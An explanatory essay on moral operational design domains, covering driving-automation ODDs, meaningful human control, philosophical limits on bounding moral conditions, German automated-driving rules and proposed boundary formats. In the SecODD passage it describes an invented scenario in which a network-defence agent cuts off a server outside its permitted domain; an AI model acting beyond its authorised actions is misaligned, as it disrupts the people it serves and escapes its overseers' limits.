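# Moral operational design domains for AI systems

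## What an operational design domain is and what the moral version adds

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions for which engineers have designed an automated system. The term comes from the car industry. A manufacturer might build a driving feature for motorways in good weather, and those conditions make up the feature's ODD. A person has to drive outside those conditions, or the car has to stop. The conditions are nearly always physical, such as road type, rain, daylight or speed.

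A moral operational design domain, or moral ODD, adds to the engineering concept the conditions in which a system ought, or ought not, to act. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) at Delft University of Technology proposed it in *Meaningful human control* as one of four properties of a system that remains under meaningful human control. Meaningful human control is a philosophical account of when people stay responsible for what a machine does.

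### The engineering term

Most engineers use the definition of an operational design domain (ODD) in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, the professional association behind many of the car industry's standards. It defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". These may include weather, geography, time of day, and things that must be present on the road or absent from it, such as lane markings. Some of the examples are very narrow. One is a driverless vehicle that works only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Another is a truck that carries parts from a sea port to a distribution center 30 miles away, along one prescribed route and only by day.

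Each feature has exactly one ODD, however many variables it includes, and the feature works as designed only when every variable is within its limits. The manufacturer sets those limits. They mostly reflect what the technology can manage, but SAE International concedes in a footnote that they may also reflect business considerations such as revenue potential and risk management. An ODD therefore depends on the manufacturer's choices as well as the machine's abilities.

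A system's operational domain is everything it could meet where people use it, and its ODD is the part of that domain that the designers have provided for. The operational domain changes as new kinds of vehicle appear and other road users get used to automated cars, but the ODD changes only when the manufacturer changes it.

Suppose a car has a feature that drives only on motorways, in dry weather and below 60 km/h. The car's operational domain also includes country lanes, snow and fast traffic, which are outside the feature's operational design domain (ODD). A dog running across a dry motorway in a traffic jam is part of the operational domain too, but it does not take the feature outside its ODD. All three conditions still hold, so the feature has to handle the dog. Rain would take the feature outside its ODD because the weather would no longer be dry.

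Who has to act when the rain starts depends on the level of automation as well as on the ODD. SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The same motorway feature could exist at several of them:

| Level | Inside the ODD | When rain is about to end the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (partial) | The feature steers and controls speed. The driver supervises it and is still driving. | The driver takes over the whole task. |
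| 3 (conditional) | The feature does all the driving. The person in the driver's seat need not supervise but must be ready to take over. | The feature issues a request to intervene. The person then drives on or brings the car to a safe stop. |
| 4 (high) | The feature does all the driving. The person is a passenger. | The person may take over. If nobody does, the feature brings the car to a stable stop. |

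A Level 5 system would drive wherever a competent person could, so it would have no operational design domain (ODD) or, in the terms of the ISO standard *Road Vehicles*, an unlimited one.

The ODD and the automation level together determine who drives outside the boundary. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say more simply that a human driver is responsible outside the ODD. That fits Level 3 fairly well but Level 4 badly, and it conflates two senses of "responsible", having the task of driving and being to blame for a crash. SAE International states that its roles concern the technical side of operating a vehicle, not the legal side. The roles are also set by design, so a person who has fallen asleep at the wheel of a Level 3 car is still the one assigned to take over. The manufacturer can therefore assign the task to someone who is unable to perform it, and an ODD does not determine whether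 that person would deserve the blame for the crash.

### Tracking and tracing

The theory of meaningful human control is an attempt to settle such questions. The phrase comes from debates over autonomous weapons, where campaigners and governments feared that machines would kill people and nobody would be properly answerable. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Many states agreed that humans should keep meaningful control of these weapons, but they had little theory of what would make control meaningful.

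In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) based an account of meaningful human control on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for an action when the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own, which is why a phobia or a brain injury can excuse someone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the theory from a single mind to a system of people and machines, and arrived at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

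Tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, as the mercury in a thermometer responds to the temperature of a room. The mercury's response is lawlike, so if the room were warmer, the column would stand higher. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add that the mercury should not move when only the humidity changes.

Tracking depends heavily on what a system would do in other circumstances. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, and it rules out systems that get the right results for the wrong reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, which most of the wolf photographs had and the husky photographs lacked. It would have labeled a husky in snow a wolf. A car that slowed down outside schools only because the streets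 there happened to be narrow would have the same defect. A system must also track both the facts and the reasons. In their military example, it must register whether children are present at a target, and it must change its behavior if the people deploying it would see that as a reason to change the plan.

Tracing requires that at least one person who designs the system or interacts with it be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. For the thermometer, this means roughly that somebody knows why mercury rises. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept the responsibility but overrate the weapon. The organization as a whole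 has the required understanding, but there is still a responsibility gap because no one person has both kinds.

The two authors treat meaningful control as necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good. A commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it, and is culpable for that reason.

They also observe that designers can improve tracking without changing the machine. A car that cannot deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists may still be under meaningful human control if separate lanes ensure that it never encounters them. This is in effect an argument for limiting a system's domain on moral grounds, and it appeared three years before anyone at Delft wrote of a moral ODD.

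### The semantic gap

A second argument for widening the ODD came from safety engineering. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019), written by a group that included engineers, a lawyer and a philosopher, describes a "semantic gap" between what people intend a system to do and the explicit specification from which engineers build it. The intentions are implicit, often ambiguous, and broader than any specification.

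They find three causes. The operational domain is too complicated and changes too much for anyone to specify in full. The system is itself complex and may keep changing as it learns. And decisions pass from people to the system, including decisions that used to require human interpretation and ethical judgment, so someone now has to spell out things that never had to be written down.

The transfer of decisions is the cause most directly relevant to a moral boundary. A driver who finds an obstacle in the lane will often cross the solid line to get around it. This breaks a traffic law, but other drivers expect it, and a car that keeps rigidly to the rules may be hit from behind. The question of how a specification should treat the line hardly arose for human drivers, because they could use their judgment on the spot.

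Carmakers narrow the gap mainly by restricting the ODD. Burton and colleagues report that Level 3 features work on certain stretches of highway, in limited weather and without overtaking, and that Level 4 cars in cities keep to areas for which detailed maps and validation data exist. Each restriction gives up part of what people wanted from the system. Machine learning lets engineers train a system on examples where they cannot write a rule, but they must still show that the learned behavior matches the intention, so the gap remains. In one of the paper's illustrations, a vision system gives an object an 83% probability of being a pedestrian in one frame and only 26% in the next, although the two frames look identical to a person.

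Burton and colleagues recommend starting with a definition of the operational domain that includes ethical and legal expectations: how much residual risk people will tolerate, which laws and precedents apply, and how attitudes differ between cultures. If designers then cannot find an acceptable response to a critical scenario, they may have to restrict the ODD or redesign the system.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues credit Burton and colleagues with the view that an ODD should reflect broader social and ethical implications. The credit is deserved, although the recommendation was about the operational domain, which Burton and colleagues don't strictly distinguish from the ODD. In a passage on product liability, for example, they describe the ODD as the operational environment. A stricter distinction is useful. People who live along a road have expectations of the cars on it, whether or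 not any designer has provided for them. Those expectations belong to the operational domain, and the ODD is where a manufacturer commits to meeting some of them.

### The Delft proposal

The Delft group started from the tracking condition, which requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people. Somebody therefore has to establish who those people are, what their reasons are, and in which circumstances those reasons count. A list of technical conditions cannot do this. The group adds that work on ODDs concentrates on expanding the domains and neglects the wider consequences for society.

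A team that included engineers, computer scientists, philosophers and designers took meaningful human control as the goal and the tracking and tracing conditions as the working principle. They brainstormed ways to achieve them and grouped the results into four properties. The moral ODD is therefore a reasoned proposal, and the paper reports no experiment with it.

A moral operational design domain has two boundaries, and the system should operate inside both. The first encloses what the people and the AI can do. It covers material elements such as roads, obstacles and weather, and relational elements such as how a vehicle interacts with pedestrians. The second encloses what the system ought to do, given the moral reasons of everyone with a stake in it.

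The authors explain the difference with a hammer. A hammer can serve as a weapon. It ought to serve for driving in nails, and common sense is enough to tell people so. When somebody does hit another person with one, the responsibility lies with the user, unless the injury came from a fault such as the head coming loose. The example is almost too easy, and the authors use it partly for contrast. With an automated car, common sense gives out much sooner. The relevant reasons might include avoiding accidents, shortening journeys and giving older people more independence. These can pull against each other, and they matter more to some people than to others. (The paper's other case is software that screens job applicants, where employers and applicants also want different things.)

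The motorway feature shows what the second boundary could add. On a dry road, traffic might be moving at 30 km/h because of a crash just ahead, with people hurt and no ambulance yet. Every condition of the ordinary ODD holds, and the feature can drive past the wreck competently. It is less clear that it should, since the person in the driver's seat may have a duty to stop and help. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues mention a similar case, in which a car recognizes an accident, pulls off the road and reminds the driver of that duty. A moral ODD for the motorway feature might list a fresh crash among the conditions in which the feature hands the decision to drive on back to a person. The Delft paper has no such entry, however, and does not specify a moral ODD for any real system.

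The authors say the idea helps only if designers define the moral ODD explicitly and build into the AI concrete means of keeping the system's actions within it.

Defining the domain explicitly supports tracing, because designers and users who can read where a system ought to act can better see the moral implications of what it does and their own responsibility for it. Designers begin with an ontology, a structured model of the things in the environment and the relations between them. They then use the literature, past cases, interviews and workshops to investigate which moral reasons matter in that setting.

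Confinement supports tracking, because a system that stays within what people regard as morally appropriate is to that extent responsive to their reasons. Existing practice offers ways to enforce the physical side of the boundary. Geofencing keeps a vehicle within a mapped area, and flight envelope protection blocks pilot commands that would take an aircraft past its operating limits. The paper offers much less for the moral side. One suggestion is to set probabilistic guarantees on outcomes, though the paper says these probably would not always hold in real applications. It accepts that the moral boundary will remain blurred and argues that informed people, not the AI, should decide when the system should depart from it. Those people may also decide that an AI system should not be used in a given context.

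Each requirement is of little use without the other. If designers define a boundary that nobody enforces, users will be well informed about a system that does not respond to their reasons. The system may behave decently if engineers enforce a boundary they have never made explicit, but nobody will be in a position to answer for its behavior.

The link to tracking also has a weak point. Unlike the mercury in a thermometer, which moves whenever the temperature does, a boundary that designers write before deployment reflects the reasons people had at the time. If those reasons change, the system carries on as before until somebody rewrites the boundary, so at best it tracks the reasons its designers foresaw. The paper seems to recognize this, since it asks elsewhere that both humans and AI agents update their representations of reasons that shift over time.

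This is one reason not to treat the moral ODD as a complete solution, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues do not. Their other three properties are that humans and AI agents have appropriate and mutually compatible representations of the system and its context, that the relevant agents have enough ability and authority over the system for humans to act on their responsibility, and that explicit links connect the AI's actions to those of humans who are aware of their moral responsibility.

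They hold that a system that completely lacks any of the four properties is not under meaningful human control, but that a system with all four may still not be fully under such control. Each property is a matter of degree and has several dimensions, so improving any of them to some extent means better tracking or tracing.

Together, these claims set a weaker requirement than the word "necessary" suggests. Only the complete absence of a moral ODD disqualifies a system, so a manufacturer with a single vague sentence about where its product should not operate could argue that it has one to some degree. The authors set no threshold and say that deciding how much is enough requires a qualitative analysis of the particular situation. They also say that the properties do not translate directly into design guidelines, because the metrics, algorithms and methods depend on the context and the system.

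A team that wanted to build a moral ODD would therefore have to fill in most of the procedure itself. It would sensibly start by checking whether the moral conditions of its domain can be bounded well enough to be useful. It would then have to choose a form for the boundary, from several that later authors have suggested, and find out whose values the boundary should express. After that, it could write the conditions into a domain description, collect scenarios in which values conflict, and test the system against them. Once the system is running, the team needs a way to detect that a boundary is near, a way to keep the system inside it, and a plan for when this fails. Somebody must also approve the domain before the system goes into service, and revise it when the world or people's reasons change.

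## Deciding whether the moral conditions can be bounded at all

Before a team chooses a form for its boundary or asks anyone about their values, it should decide whether the moral conditions can be bounded at all. For some uses, the answer should be no. A team that skips this question will probably still produce a boundary, but one that contains only the conditions the team found easy to write down.

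The physical ODD offers limited guidance. Engineers can measure rain in millimeters per hour, test the car in increasingly heavy rain, and set the limit where its performance falls below an acceptable level. Choosing that level involves values, but the rain itself is measurable. Moral relevance depends on what an event means, the relationships between the people involved, and their reasons. A man leading a crying child to a car may be the child's father or a kidnapper, and a camera would record much the same thing in either case.

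Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, argue that machines lack semantics and contextual awareness. A picture labeled "cat" gives a machine no knowledge of cats, and a value such as dignity can't be computed. They imagine a coffee machine whose program decides whom to serve and turns out to serve young men but never old women. The machine has no concept of age or sex, but people can reasonably see its behavior as discrimination. Measuring a single cup would not have revealed this, because the wrong lies in the pattern and in what the pattern means to people.

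The claim about semantics is more disputable than it was in 2023, since language models can now describe the social side of a scene quite well. But the problem would remain even if a system described every scene perfectly. Somebody would still have to decide which descriptions should make it stop, and no test of the car's performance would settle that. Older arguments in philosophy and law suggest that the task may even be impossible.

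### Reasons that change direction

Moral particularists deny that principles are the best way to understand morality. Their most prominent argument, which owes most to the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, starts from holism about reasons, the view that a feature that favors an action in one case can count against it in another, or not count at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) uses the example of a funny remark. Its humor is often a reason to make it, but may be no reason at all if the remark would also be offensive. Philosophers call the offensiveness in that case a defeater. A receptive audience is an enabler, a background condition that lets the humor count.

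Road traffic has similar cases. A person standing in front of a stopped driverless taxi is normally a reason for the taxi to wait, but if that person is trying to attack the passenger, it is a reason to leave as soon as the taxi safely can. Physical attributes rarely reverse their effect like this. Heavy rain, for example, consistently worsens a camera's view.

W. D. Ross proposed a more moderate view in 1930. He listed "prima facie" duties, such as gratitude, which always count, although a conflicting duty may outweigh them. Philosophers now often call these pro tanto duties. If Ross was right, a team could at least list the considerations to look for. But Ross saw no use in exceptionless principles about what to do overall, and a boundary has to settle whether the system should drive, all things considered. Dancy rejects even a list of considerations that always count. Cullity (2002), in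 *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons*, examines a weaker particularism in which some considerations vary in direction and others stay constant. This view would allow a boundary that relied only on the constant ones.

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, who also wrote the encyclopedia entry, have a better reply. They point out that reasons may vary in a regular way, so holism alone does not rule out principles. Kant arguably thought that happiness counts in favor of an action only when the action is consistent with the moral law. That view is holistic, and it is also a principle. McKeever and Ridge propose "default principles", each of which names a feature that gives a reason other things being equal. They argue that people could not become skilled at moral judgment unless a finite number of features, enablers and defeaters worked in regular ways. "Wait for a person ahead, unless that person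 is attacking the passenger" would be a default principle with one defeater.

Critics doubt that moral skill requires so much order, and some think this skill can fail in entirely new circumstances. Engineers face the more mundane difficulty that even a finite list of defeaters may be too long for anyone to write, and the people writing it would not know when they had finished.

A boundary helps by keeping the context steady. Holism is a claim about what is possible across all cases, so a feature could still count the same way in every case that one system actually meets. These philosophers were not writing about machines, but the implication for design is fairly clear. A truck that carries parts along one prescribed route by day will seldom meet a person whose presence has an unusual meaning, while a taxi in a city center at two in the morning will meet such people regularly. Holism therefore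 limits how wide a moral ODD can be but still allows narrow ones.

Particularists also object to principles as practical guides. David McNaughton called them "at best useless and at worst a hindrance", because people who rely on them force complicated situations into familiar categories. Generalists answer that a principle adopted in advance protects people from special pleading, or interpreting their duties to suit themselves. This answer applies well to manufacturers, because a company that would earn more from a wider domain has a motive to find each borderline case acceptable, and a written limit makes that harder to do without being noticed.

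The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions research in which rules often outperformed expert judgment. That evidence comes largely from tasks such as clinical prediction, where people can check afterwards who was right, so it supports moral rules only weakly. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Ethics without Principles* quotes Dancy's view that we can rely on people to do mostly the right thing without principles. Even if he is right about people, that doesn't justify relying on a self-driving car in the same way.

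### Words with a settled core and a doubtful edge

Even if the team finds stable moral conditions, it still has to put them into words, and those words won't settle every case. The standard legal example of this problem is H. L. A. Hart's rule forbidding vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy automobiles. In the 1958 passage that Harvard's *Legal Theory* reproduces, Hart concluded that general words have "a core of settled meaning" surrounded by "a penumbra of debatable cases". He later called this feature of rules open texture.

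A moral ODD would contain many vague terms, such as "vulnerable passenger", "person in distress" and "private moment". Physical conditions can be vague too, but engineers can replace "heavy rain" with a rainfall rate and lose little. Replacing "distress" with a decibel level would change the meaning of the condition.

Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025), in another paper called *Mind the Gaps*, met the problem when they encoded the UK Highway Code's rules on junctions for simulated cars. Rules that use the word MUST are based on statutes, and breaking them is an offense. Most of the others tell drivers what they "should" do or tell them to "take extra care". Sartor, Wyner and Contissa observe that people know how to deal with such wording but that we can't assume autonomous agents do, and that a faithful encoding may need additional rules to supply common sense. A single rule can contain both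 kinds of language. Rule 171 requires drivers to stop behind the line at a stop sign, which is easy to encode, but it then requires them to wait for "a safe gap in the traffic", which is harder to encode.

Hart left the penumbra, the cases that the rules do not decide, to judges. According to Pomona College's notes *Hart and judges*, he thought a judge should decide such cases on sensible considerations and not search old statutes and cases for something resembling a rule. A car has no judge to consult when it meets a doubtful case, so its designers need one fixed answer for all of them. The cautious answer is to treat them as outside the domain.

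Lon Fuller, who debated Hart in the *Harvard Law Review*, denied that even the core was safe. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, describes Fuller as insisting that a rule's language could never determine a legal outcome by itself. Fuller's counterexample was a working military truck that local people want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but the rule was hardly meant to keep it out. Permissions can have a similar problem. The motorway feature may be permitted to keep driving when it comes upon a fresh crash, though the people who wrote its conditions might have wanted it to stop. Keeping to the core reduces such errors but does not eliminate them.

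### Recognizing the case

Recognizing that a situation is morally loaded already takes much of the skill that the boundary was supposed to make unnecessary. The philosopher John McDowell held that one knows what to do, occasion by occasion, "by being a certain kind of person" who sees situations in a distinctive way, not by applying universal principles. If that is right, a car would need something like this way of seeing just to notice that it had reached the edge of its moral ODD. McDowell also argued that evaluative concepts are "shapeless", meaning that the things they cover share no pattern describable in non-evaluative terms, in which case no combination of sensor readings would match them.

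Generalists reply that people can also just see that a sentence is ungrammatical, even though grammar has rules. The claim about shapelessness is harder to dismiss, and philosophers have not settled it.

Designers can avoid part of the circle by having people identify the morally relevant features. Evans and colleagues want experts to do this at the design stage by going through the ODD and marking features such as the fact that a particular person is the car's passenger. If the experts also mark children, the car has to recognize a child, which may be difficult but doesn't require moral skill. However, the experts can mark only the features they foresee.

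Robbins (2019), in *AI and the path to envelopment*, looks instead for surroundings in which a machine needs no moral reasoning. In robotics, an envelope is the space that a robot can reach. The philosopher Luciano Floridi used the term for fitting an environment to a machine's limited abilities, including in his 2013 lecture *Enveloping the World*. A dishwasher works because the whole job happens inside a closed box. A humanoid robot at the sink would have to judge whether an abrasive brush suits a nonstick pan, and it might mistake a tablet computer for a plate.

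Robbins turns Floridi's explanation of when robots succeed into a condition for when they are acceptable. People must know a machine's training data, possible inputs, function, possible outputs and boundaries, but they need not know how it reaches its answers. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, outputs only legal moves, whatever position it receives. Cortis, another of Robbins's examples, checks emergency calls for voice patterns associated with cardiac arrest and reports only whether it has found one. If it misses a cardiac arrest, Robbins argues, the caller is no worse off than without it. That may be too generous, since an operator who trusts the software could become less alert, but people can still list the possible errors and discuss them.

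Envelopment suggests that a boundary only has to pick out some conditions that are sufficient for permission, without separating every right use from every wrong one. The system may act when those conditions hold and stays out otherwise, even though acting might have been all right. This can work even for shapeless concepts. Nobody can list everything that counts as cruel, but it is easy to name things that do not, such as washing plates in a closed box.

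The difficulty is showing that the listed conditions are sufficient. Richard Holton suggested that moral principles contain an unspoken "that's it" clause, so that a lie is wrong if no other principle supersedes the one against lying, given the facts. A permission needs a similar clause. Driving along a road is fine if the surface is dry, the traffic is slow, and nothing else about the situation matters. A machine cannot confirm that last condition by checking everything else one item at a time. A dishwasher doesn't need to, because its closed box physically keeps out most other things, but an open road has no such barrier. The circularity objection is therefore weak against dishwashers and much stronger against city traffic.

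Robbins considers driverless cars unethical to implement because he thinks it is too difficult to create a fully enveloped road, which would have no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. He treats envelopment as nearly all or nothing. But the restricted ODDs that carmakers already use are partial envelopes, and it seems more useful to ask how much a car could still encounter that its designers didn't foresee, and how much harm could follow.

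Robbins also warns that an envelope can be unethical. If road funding went to roads for driverless cars, people who could not afford one might have to drive their existing cars on crumbling roads.

### Disagreement and change

People who accept that a moral boundary is possible may still disagree about where it lies. The fourteen members of Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) included a former constitutional judge, a Catholic bishop and two car company executives. They could not reach a consensus on what a car should do when several people are already in imminent danger and it cannot save them all. They did agree that designers should keep cars out of dilemmas, if necessary by limiting them to controllable traffic environments. People may therefore find it easier to agree on a boundary than on a rule for what to do beyond it.

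A cautious team could permit only what every affected group accepts. The permitted area would shrink with each group the team consulted, and it might disappear. This method is not neutral, because some groups will object to the refusals. Settling such disputes is a separate task, but a team should know at this stage whether there is anything all the groups accept.

Values also change, and no instrument detects when they do. Physical limits change too, usually because the technology improves, but engineers can find an outdated rain limit by testing the car again. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add that reasons differ across contexts as well as over time, so a boundary could become wrong because the operator moved the cars to another town.

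Evans and colleagues reply that people should keep reviewing and updating the rules. For this to work, someone must be able to withdraw a permission quickly. Germany's Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), provides for this. If an authority revokes its approval of an area for driverless cars, the revocation applies even while the operator contests it.

### A sharp line inside a blurred one

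None of these replies produces a precise moral boundary. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues concede that theirs will stay blurred because nobody can quantify the morally relevant elements and people disagree about them. Deciding whether an AI system stays within its moral ODD therefore requires a deliberate analysis of the system, the people around it and their surroundings, and is, they write, "not a binary check".

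This fits awkwardly with the engineering concept, in which a feature is either inside its ODD or outside it. A car also has to act at every moment and cannot wait for a deliberate analysis. Designers can reconcile the two by drawing a sharp line well inside the blurred one and leaving the cases in between to people, although this excludes many cases that would have been fine.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people request 1,000 trips from a driverless taxi service, and 40 of them would be morally wrong for it to make. If the designers draw a conservative boundary that refuses 100 trips, including 38 of the 40, the service refuses 62 acceptable trips and still makes 2 wrong ones.

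| | Acceptable trips | Wrong trips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 898 | 2 | 900 |
| Refused | 62 | 38 | 100 |
| Total | 960 | 40 | 1,000 |

With the boundary, the share of the service's trips that are wrong falls from 4% to about 0.2%. The boundary prevents 95% of the wrong trips, although 62% of its refusals are mistakes. A boundary can therefore be useful even when it is quite a poor guide to right and wrong.

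Whether the boundary is worth having depends on *k*, how many times worse a wrongly allowed trip is than a wrongly refused one. If a wrongly refused trip counts as 1, the total moral loss is 40*k* with no boundary, 2*k* + 62 with the boundary, and 960 with no service, because nobody gets any of the acceptable trips. The boundary is better than unrestricted service when *k* is above about 1.6, and better than no service when *k* is below 449. Many people would put *k* between 1.6 and 449 if a wrongly allowed trip means driving past somebody who needs help. If it means a death that would not otherwise have happened, they might put *k* far above 449 and prefer no service. Others would refuse to put the two kinds of error on one scale. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving holds that protecting individuals takes precedence over all other utilitarian considerations.

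In practice a team would not have these figures. Somebody has to judge which trips are wrong, and two groups might count differently. Wrong refusals are especially hard to count, because the trips never took place.

The total of 62 also doesn't show which passengers are refused. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 requests come from people who cannot get out of a car unaided, and the designers exclude all of them because nobody would be there to help if the car stopped. Five of those trips would have been wrong, but the other 45 would have been acceptable. These passengers lose all 45, while everyone else loses 17 of 915 acceptable trips, or about 2%. The commission lists people with reduced mobility among those who would benefit most from automated driving, so a cautious boundary could exclude some of the people with the best claim to the service.

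Refused passengers also travel in other ways, and some will drive when they are tired. The commission considers that introducing automated driving may be ethically required where it would reduce harm. If it does reduce harm, refusing passengers can lead to deaths as well as inconvenience.

### What the German rules leave open

Rule 8 of the commission's twenty rules covers genuine dilemmas, such as a choice between one human life and another. The commission held that these depend on the specific situation and on unpredictable behavior by the people in it, so nobody can clearly standardize them or program them in a way that is ethically beyond question. Its reasoning is partly legal. A driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several acts unlawfully but not necessarily culpably. Courts make such judgments afterwards, considering the special circumstances, and the commission did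 not think anyone could readily turn them into general rules beforehand.

The commission was more willing to generalize about property. Rule 7 requires programmers to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. The commission saw that this could go wrong, since the damaged property might be a road tanker that spills its oil or a large city's power grid. This is an example of Dancy's point about context. The commission adopted the rule anyway because it was feasible and seemed likely to do the most good in most cases.

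Rule 9 prohibits any distinction by age, sex, or physical or mental condition when an accident is unavoidable, and it prohibits offsetting victims against one another. Under the same rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".

In 2021 the German legislature put some of this into the Road Traffic Act. A car with an autonomous driving function must have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If harm is unavoidable, the system must take account of the importance of what is at stake, with human life first. If it must endanger one life or another, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics. The act contains no equivalent of the ban on offsetting victims, and no duty to save the greater number either. The legislature thus regulated the parts that the commission had found fairly easy to standardize and left the hardest choice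 open. (A decree of 2022 added that the system must not put its occupants' lives ahead of those of other people.)

The act draws a mainly physical boundary. Driverless cars may operate only in a defined area of public road that the responsible authority has approved. An exception applies when a car could continue only by breaking a traffic law, as when something blocks the lane beside a solid line. The act then requires the car to enter a minimal risk condition and propose possible maneuvers to a human supervisor, who decides whether to release one. The car has to recognize that it would be breaking a rule, and a person judges whether the breach is justified. Open-textured traffic rules will sometimes make the breach difficult to recognize, but recognizing it is a much smaller task than moral judgment.

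### When not to deploy

The commission did not regard unsolvable dilemmas as a reason to ban automated driving. It would license a system only if the system promised to cause less harm than human drivers do, and it accepted technologically unavoidable risks on that condition. A use can therefore have some cases that nobody can bound and still be acceptable overall. Neither Robbins nor the Delft group offers a checklist for the uses that are not, but their arguments and the German rules support several grounds for holding a system back:

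- Its function is wrong in itself. Robbins applies envelopment only to machines with ethical functions, and a well-understood machine for making a superbug is still a machine for making a superbug.
- Nobody can describe conditions, in terms that the system or its operator can check in time, under which the use is clearly acceptable. Robbins's example is a robot that would look at incoming hospital patients, talk to them, and decide their place in line.
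- Unforeseen situations could lead to grave harm, and there is no good evidence that the system would cause less of it than people do.
- A boundary tight enough to keep out the wrong cases would also keep out the people whom the system was for, or would force bystanders to accept changes to their surroundings that they have good reason to reject.
- Doubtful cases would arise too quickly or too often for a person to decide them. The Delft proposal relies on people for those cases, so it has no answer for a system that leaves them no time.
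- Those affected reject the use altogether. A job applicant who objects to any software judging character from facial expressions will not accept it because an employer uses it in fewer interviews.

A team that stops for one of these reasons can try again with a narrower use. For example, it might replace the triage robot with a program that flags one symptom for a nurse, or the city taxi with a shuttle on a closed campus.

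## Choosing the form the boundary will take

Once a team has found a use it can bound, it has to decide what the boundary will specify. Published proposals use the same vocabulary but specify different things. Some list the conditions in which a system may operate. Others list the goals it may give up when it cannot meet them all, or the moral decisions it may make. The choice determines what engineers can check.

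### A region of permitted conditions

The simplest form keeps the ordinary ODD and adds morally relevant attributes. The Delft proposal takes this form, and *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) defines the resulting moral ODD as the set of conditions in which a system, given its design, will operate in a way that people consider morally acceptable.

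One example is Goalkeeper, a naval anti-missile system that can fire without a human command. Navies use this mode only in open water and against fast incoming missiles, where falling debris does less harm and the targets are easy to identify. None of these conditions is moral in itself. Open water matters because few bystanders are likely to be there, and an engineer can check a ship's position on a chart much more easily than the absence of bystanders. But using open water as a proxy for the absence of bystanders can fail, for instance if a fishing boat is nearby.

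The definition also allows for an empty moral ODD, which amounts to a ban. If a system can do great harm and is too unpredictable for people to control, there may be no acceptable way to use it.

*SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) defines a region in more detail for software agents that defend computer networks. Its domain has four dimensions: the assets an agent may touch (*A*), the time windows (*T*), the sensitivity of the data (*D*) and the permitted responses (*P*). The domain is a subset of *A* × *T* × *D* × *P*, the set of all combinations of the four. It therefore covers actions as well as conditions, and it can permit an action on one asset and forbid it on another. In the paper's worked example, the agent may isolate a test machine on its own but needs two people's approval to isolate a customer-facing service, and it may never revoke credentials across a whole organization.

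An auditor can look up each logged action and see whether its combination was in the domain. The reliability of this check depends on the list. In one of Kang and colleagues' invented scenarios, an agent sees files being renamed in bulk on an important server, takes this for ransomware and cuts the server off. The renaming was an approved migration, but nobody had recorded the migration window in the domain. In the audit, the action falls outside the domain because the agent should fall back to giving advice when information about planned changes is missing.

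Kang and colleagues also add a predicate that can widen the domain. For example, strong signs of ransomware and a fresh integrity check might temporarily allow the agent to isolate a production system that is normally off limits. This makes the domain less rigid, but engineers must test the widening rule as well as the list. The formula also needs correcting, because it applies the predicate only to combinations already in the domain, while the ransomware example requires admitting one from outside.

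If a team excluded fresh crashes from the motorway feature's domain, testers could stage one and see whether the feature hands the decision to a person, but they could not test whether the exclusion was right. The domain also does not specify how the car should choose between options while all the domain's conditions are met.

### Starting from conflicts

In *Brake or Drive*, Rakow and Schwammberger (2023) wanted to translate highway codes into a form that machines can reason about. They expected the rules to conflict with one another, with moral values and with a car's goals. Drivers already face such conflicts, for example when they mount the sidewalk to let an ambulance pass.

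Their paper does not cite the Delft proposal, but it calls for something similar under the name "moral operational domains". Designers would define when a car may make particular moral decisions and when it must. The obligation is new, since a system limited to a region of permitted conditions can always comply by stopping or handing over control. But if a truck's load is about to fall onto the road, there may be no time to hand over, and a car without moral guidance would probably behave badly.

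Rakow and Schwammberger want cars to use several moral theories, ranked by priority. The legislature's theory would come first, with values such as saving lives and avoiding injury, and the manufacturer's would rank considerably lower. The owner's preferences, such as saving fuel, could also count. The car would sort its options into rough classes, from morally very good to bad, and give each classification a confidence value. If it could not choose with enough confidence, it would return the decision to a person. Rakow and Schwammberger do not settle how to combine theories that contradict each other.

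They also sketch a way to find out where such a domain is needed. It uses model checking, in which software explores every state that a formal model can reach:

1. Engineers strip the traffic rules of their context and look for conflicts. "You may drive 50 km/h" then conflicts with "you may drive 100 km/h".
2. They put the context back. One limit applies in villages and the other outside them, so this conflict disappears.
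3. They add a model of the vehicle. A light pizza-delivery robot never has to choose between making way for an ambulance and respecting a bridge's weight limit.
4. They add moral values where a conflict remains. A car taking a badly injured person to the hospital might be allowed to mount an empty sidewalk if this could save a life and would cause no injury or damage.

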